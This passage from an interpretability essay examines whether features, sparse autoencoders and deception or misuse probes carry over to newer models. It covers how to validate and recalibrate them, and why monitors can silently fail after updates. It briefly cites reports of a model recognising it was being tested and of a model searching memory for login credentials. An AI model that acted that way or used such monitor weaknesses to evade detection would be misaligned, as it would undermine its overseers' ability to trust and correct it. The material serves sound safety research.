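If mediation fails by $\epsilon_m$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_r$, the second agent's variable determines the first's to within $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r$ bits. Here that is $0 + 2 \times 0.058$, or about 0.12 bits, so an agent that knows the bias almost knows the majority. The reverse doesn't hold. The majority is redundant but doesn't mediate, and knowing that heads won doesn't reveal whether the coin lands heads 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

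The theorem gives much more reason to expect some features to persist than others. Any page of a French novel shows what language the novel is in, so a model that accounts for what the pages have in common must somehow encode the language. But a single false sentence on page 200 may leave no trace on page 10. Information about that sentence would then not be redundant across pages, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a later model to represent it in any particular way.

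Neural networks may also fail to meet the conditions. A more capable model predicts some things differently from the old one, although the two need to agree only about the chosen parts. Its activations at one layer may not account for everything those parts have in common. Some parts of the world also have no natural latent.

Even when the conditions hold, the result is weaker than a researcher needs, because the old feature could be any function of $\Lambda_B$, which is everything the new model represents. Suppose the new model has two variables that are each 0 or 1, and the old feature is present when exactly one of them is 1. The new model then fully determines the old feature, but no linear probe on those two variables can read it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, because they are the smallest variables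 that suffice, but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

A more capable model may also represent concepts that its predecessors lacked and its users had not thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that became stronger than any human at chess by training only on games against itself.

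The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers looked for a sparse direction in the network's activations that separated the chosen continuation from inferior ones. Positions in the chosen continuation had to score consistently higher along that direction, or consistently lower if the plan was to prevent something.

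Most of the resulting directions were of little use, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier training checkpoint that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then compared how well the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and in human games could reconstruct each remaining concept. They dropped 27.1 per cent of these concepts because AlphaZero's games didn't consistently give the better reconstruction.

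Four of the world's best grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's improvement amounts to one puzzle. The study had no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The results suggest that strong players can learn something from the concepts, but they are weak evidence of how much.

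The concepts were also partly familiar to humans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. Human players know this trick, but AlphaZero uses it to prepare a queen sacrifice that many players would not consider. The researchers also linked this concept to familiar ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. A catalogue of known features would have helped describe the new concept but would not have included it. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have fewer new concepts of this kind than AlphaZero, though reinforcement learning on difficult problems could give them more.

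### Finer features, loops and new designs

A larger model has more dimensions, so it can store more features with less interference. It may have separate features for chess openings and endgames where a smaller model has only one for chess. This is plausible but hard to confirm with SAEs, because a larger dictionary splits features even when the model stays the same. But features don't always become finer as a model develops. In Bayazit and colleagues' study of Pythia, general grammatical detectors replaced detectors for particular word fragments.

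A later model could also represent an old concept in a different shape. A blog essay, *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, separates the debate about whether whole representations converge from a debate about which units they share, such as directions or circles. In the weekday loop in GPT-2 mentioned earlier, day $i$ lies roughly at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{7}\right).$$

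If a model represents weekdays as evenly spaced points on a unit circle, a probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish those two. Both coordinates are needed to place each day equally far from the next. Moving every day forward by two also requires a rotation, which no single steering direction can produce. If an old model had seven separate weekday directions and its successor had a loop, the concept would have survived, but a list of seven directions would describe the new representation badly.

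New architectures could change the features themselves, not just the coordinates that represent them. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that switching from a transformer to Mamba made little difference to the features, though they tested only small models trained on the same text. Training pressure on a feature that developers use for monitoring could also change that feature.

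### Persistence, refinement and replacement

Three things can happen to an old feature in a new model. The first is that it persists, meaning that one direction in the new model responds to the same inputs and has the same effects. The feature's label then remains correct, and the researcher only has to find that direction in the new model's coordinates. Based on the arguments above, this is most likely for features that are common, useful for many tasks and evident from many parts of a text, such as the text's language or topic.

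A more capable model may instead split the feature into several. Suppose the old model has one feature for deception, while the new one has perpendicular directions $d_1$ for lies told by fictional characters and $d_2$ for lies told to the user. If 90 per cent of the lies in the text used to fit a linear map are fictional, the steering direction carried over is the weighted average $0.9d_1 + 0.1d_2$, which mostly pushes the model towards fiction. A probe carried over to the new model can do better if there are enough examples of both kinds, because the regression then finds $d_1 + d_2$, which detects either. With too few lies to users, the ridge penalty shrinks the $d_2$ component and the probe may miss them. In both cases, the label "deception" is correct but too coarse for a monitor that should ignore novels. The old feature can still guide the search for $d_1$ and $d_2$.

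Replacement is the worst case for the researcher because the old feature can still seem to work. The new model may rely on a different variable that usually occurs together with the old one, so a probe carried over from the old model scores well on familiar text but fails where only one of the two occurs. For example, a plural detector that works on whole words and an old detector for the ending "ans" will both fire on "vans", but only the plural detector will fire on "mice". Steering with the old direction may have no effect. The researcher then has to discover and label the new variable, though knowing the old feature's function, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, suggests which behaviour to trace it from.

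## Whether reuse saves work, and how to check a carried-over feature

Olah's sentence about footholds is partly about effort. Even if an old feature persists in a new model, carrying it over is worthwhile only if finding and checking it there takes less work than discovering it again. Most of the work of starting again is in running the model on a large body of text to collect activations, training SAEs on them, labelling the latents and validating the labels.

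### Collecting activations and training SAEs

The amount of work depends on how much of the model researchers want to cover. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that the SAEs for Gemma 2 took about 15 per cent as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the larger suite for the next generation, Gemma 3, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for Gemma 2, and training over a trillion parameters. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also called *Gemma Scope 2*, lists SAEs for every layer of five models. Each layer has twelve, one for each combination of three places, two widths and two levels of sparsity, and some layers have more.

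In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team did the same for seven models from two successive generations, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The team trained two SAEs for each of the 272 layers across these models, so the release contains 544 SAEs with about 37 million latents in total.

About three quarters of these SAEs, including all of those for Qwen3, are for base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds a suite for the chat versions of Qwen3. It was trained on public text because the Qwen Team had used its own private data. Researchers have now trained separate suites for the base and chat versions of the same models, although base SAEs often work on chat models.

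### Labels are cheap to write and expensive to check

Automated labelling costs little per latent. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), describing every latent in a collection called GPT-2-RES-25k would cost about $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. The cost per latent is

$$P_{in}\,(T_{prompt} + T_{feature}) + P_{out}\,T_{out},$$

where $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$ are the prices of input and output tokens, $T_{prompt}$ and $T_{feature}$ count the tokens in the instructions and in the latent's example texts, and $T_{out}$ counts those in the answer. GPT-4o's tokens cost about 17 times as much as GPT-4o-mini's, which accounts for the whole difference.

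More careful labelling takes more calls. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that proposes a label, writes test cases, checks them against the latent and revises the label, over four rounds. This takes 13 calls and costs $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times as much as asking once. With the most capable models, it would cost just under $0.13 per latent. At these rates, labelling all 37 million Qwen latents would cost about $6,600 with single calls, $220,000 with revisions and up to $4.8 million with revisions by the most capable models.

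Checking whether a latent is interpretable can cost much more than labeling it. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a language-model judge tested 141 latents for $28.76, or about 20 cents each, and found 17 interpretable ones. Testing only latents that reappear across training seeds lowered the cost per interpretable latent from $1.69 to $0.33, but found only 9. It also requires SAEs from other seeds, and training two more would probably cost more than judging all 141 latents. A simpler filter is to test only latents that detect a particular type of amino acid, which would have found 14 interpretable latents among 25 tested, with no extra training.

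These prices don't include the time people spend working out which latents matter. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online journal, that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to interpret. Many concern syntax or word choice. A catalogue of latents that earlier researchers found important could save some of this time, even if automated labelling cost almost nothing.

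### For probes, the labelled text is the reusable part

Training a probe takes far less computation than training a suite of SAEs, but the examples must be labelled. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters, but its training data include more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents. A language model labelled each passage by working through a series of policy questions, often in several calls.

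The labels describe the text, not Beam's activations. Alfano and colleagues included conversations written by other models and ran them through Beam to get the activations. They could run the same conversations through Beam's successor and train a new probe without relabelling anything, provided that their policy on misuse stayed the same.

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini also use the activations of the model they monitor. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training took so little compute that they ran each design from 100 random seeds and kept the best, except on very long inputs of up to a million tokens, where training took 22 times as much compute.

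Carrying over a probe's direction saves little if the developer still has the labelled examples. Reuse saves more if the examples are gone, for instance because they contained private conversations, or if researchers found the direction through an SAE and never had a labelled dataset for it.

### When a library pays for itself

Suppose that building a library of labelled features costs $L$ once. Attaching a new model to it costs $a$, checking the carried-over features costs $c$, and a fresh analysis of one model, including validation, costs $f$. For $N$ models, reuse costs $L + N(a + c)$ and starting again each time costs $Nf$. Reuse is cheaper when

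$$N > \frac{L}{f - a - c}.$$

Published figures don't give all four quantities in the same units, so the following numbers are invented. If $L = 100$, $f = 40$, $a = 2$ and $c = 8$, reuse saves 30 units of work per model and the threshold is $100/30$, or about 3.3 models, so the library saves work overall from the fourth model onward. Three models take 130 units with reuse, compared with 120 when starting again for each one, and four models take 140 compared with 160.

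Automation can postpone this point, because it also makes starting again cheaper. If it cuts $f$ to 15 and changes nothing else, reuse saves only 5 units per model. The two approaches then cost the same for 20 models, and the library pays only from the twenty-first. Other changes to the invented example have these effects:

| $L$ | $f$ | $a$ | $c$ | Reuse pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 8 | The 4th model |
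| 100 | 15 | 2 | 8 | The 21st |
| 40 | 15 | 2 | 8 | The 9th |
| 100 | 15 | 2 | 2 | The 10th |
| 100 | 15 | 2 | 13 | Never |

In the third row, automation is assumed to reduce the work of building the library too, which is likely because much of the work is the same. In the fourth row, it reduces the work of checking instead. In the last row, checking takes so much work that reuse saves nothing on any model.

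The rule holds only if the library replaces the whole fresh analysis. If it replaces only a share $s$, because the new model also has features the library lacks, then $f$ in the formula becomes $sf$. In the first example, $s = 0.7$ moves the break-even point from the fourth model to the sixth. With $f = 15$ and $s = 0.6$, reuse avoids 9 units of work per model but adds 10, so it never saves work overall. A team that has to train a full SAE anyway, to look for new features, may be in this position.

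If a library already exists, the work of building it no longer matters to the decision. Reuse is then worthwhile for the next model whenever $a + c$ is less than the work it avoids. This favours researchers who work with open models, since Google DeepMind and the Qwen Team have released their SAEs for anyone to use.

### What developers reuse in practice

McDougall and colleagues carried features over only from base models to their chat versions. They started each chat model's SAE from the base model's and trained it further on conversations, citing the transfer results of Kissane and colleagues. This made training faster and kept the two SAEs directly comparable. They reused most of the training method from Gemma 2, but they describe starting the SAEs for the Gemma 3 base models from random values, not from Gemma 2's SAEs.

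Anthropic tried SAE features as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview two months later, it trained an SAE on a snapshot of that model. An automated pipeline then wrote pairs of contrasting texts to find latents for a prepared list of concepts, such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. The researchers also extracted directions for emotions and personality traits using methods from their earlier work. A list of concepts and a method for finding them can carry over to the next model even if every direction is new.

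The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, relies on a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and produces a written explanation of it. This tool has no numbered list of latents to label or carry over, so a catalogue is less necessary. Its explanations still need checking, because Anthropic warned in April that a similar tool might invent details.

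In describing these methods, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind mentions carrying a labelled dictionary from one model generation to the next, though they may do so without publishing it. OpenAI's practice is harder to judge. Alfano and colleagues tested a probe design from Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI, but we can't tell from the design whether OpenAI retrains its probes for each new model.

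### Checking a carried-over feature

After carrying a deception probe into a new model, the first step is to test it by running the new model on labelled examples that weren't used to fit the probe or the map. The examples should match the intended use. If the probe is meant to catch a model deceiving its user, the examples should include cases where the model does so, not just stories about liars. Anthropic had this problem when it used latents to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts, and its researchers had to remove cases where latents were active because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it.

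A modest number of examples is enough for a rough estimate. If the probe detects 85 of 100 deceptive cases, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/100},$$

or about 3.6 percentage points. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent takes many more honest examples, because 100 of them would produce only one false alarm on average. With 1,000, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Honest examples are usually easier to collect than deceptive ones.

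Next, the researcher needs a control to check whether the score reflects deception in particular. One option is to carry over an unrelated feature, such as chess, with the same map and test it on the same examples. If the deception probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and the chess probe 0.80, most of the apparent success probably comes from another difference between the two sets of texts, such as their length. A stricter control would use a feature closer to deception, such as fiction or disagreement.

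Texts that should not activate the feature provide another control. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview internally recognised when it was being tested. These signs appeared in 7.6 per cent of its turns in simulated audits, but in only about 0.3 per cent of 2,700 turns from real use within the company. The second figure helps show how often the method gives false positives.

The third step is to train a new probe on the new model with some of the labelled examples, then compare both probes on the rest to measure how much the transfer lost. If the carried-over probe scores 0.75 and the new one 0.76, the task is hard at that layer, but the old direction is about as good as the researcher can expect. If the new one scores 0.95 instead, the old direction misses much of what the model represents.

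Once the researcher has a working new probe, the old one may be useful only as a check, because it wasn't fitted to the new examples. If every deceptive example in the new set happens to mention money, the new probe may learn to detect money instead of deception. The old probe is less likely to make the same mistake, so if the two disagree, the researcher has a reason to inspect the examples.

These three steps test only whether the direction detects the concept. To claim that the feature influences the model's behaviour, the researcher also has to add or remove the direction and compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. Results from an earlier model can't replace this test, because Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed even during the post-training of one model.

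Testing a feature at one steering strength is not enough either. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for login credentials. Moderately amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic had expected that amplification might encourage the search. Suppressing the latent also reduced it, because the model no longer considered that approach and tried to do the task by ordinary means. A researcher who tested only suppression would conclude that the latent promotes the search, the opposite of what amplification alone would suggest.

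### A probe can rank texts correctly and still raise false alarms

AUROC measures only whether deceptive texts tend to score above honest ones. A monitor also needs a threshold, and an update can shift all the scores relative to the old threshold without changing their order. Suppose the scores of honest texts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 per cent of honest texts. If an update adds 1 to every score, honest or deceptive, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags 9 per cent of honest texts.

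Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that this happens with real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless ones, and then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged after 16 public model updates. In a first group of nine comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In a second group of nine, it doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed these changes.

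Shire and Kim could predict most of these changes from the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after the update. A check based on those two numbers flagged 92 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2 per cent. The check passed 90 per cent of the other cases. To restore the intended rate, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1 per cent of them. This needs no new labels, and it worked in all nine comparisons in the first group.

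Mapping the activations back to the old model's coordinates did not remove the need for a new threshold. With a ridge map, the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases tested. With a Procrustes map, it was off by that much in 13. These maps linked models to their own updates, so there is even less reason to trust an old threshold after transfer between separately trained models.

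A new threshold corrects the rate of false alarms but doesn't restore a feature that has weakened. The probe may still catch a smaller share of harmful prompts than before, and measuring that share requires labelled harmful examples. Shire and Kim cite Das and Fioretto, who advise retraining probes after fine-tuning because accuracy fell at most layers when they moved probes from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. For the same two models, Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate at their chosen layer stayed within a factor of two. The choice of layer may explain the difference, but accuracy and false-alarm rate are also different measures.

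### When a carried-over probe finds nothing

If a carried-over deception probe never exceeds its threshold, the new model may not be deceiving anyone. But the probe would also stay below its threshold if the feature's direction had moved, if the map had missed it or if the scores had shifted down. The transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model behaves deceptively in some set of transcripts, and that a working probe misses such behaviour 10 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the researcher knows that the probe works, finding nothing lowers the chance of deception from 20 to 2.4 per cent. If there is an even chance that the transfer broke the probe, so that it never detects anything, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 12 per cent.

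The labelled examples from the earlier checks help to separate the explanations:

| Carried-over probe on known cases | Newly trained probe on the same cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detects them | Detects them | The old direction still works for cases like these |
| Misses them | Detects them | The direction moved, or the map missed it |
| Misses them | Misses them | The model lacks a linear feature at that layer, or there are too few examples |

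In the first case alone, a negative result on other transcripts is good evidence that the concept is absent from them. Even then, the evidence covers only deception that resembles the known examples. In the third case, the researcher can try other layers, more examples or a non-linear probe before concluding that the new model doesn't represent the concept at all.
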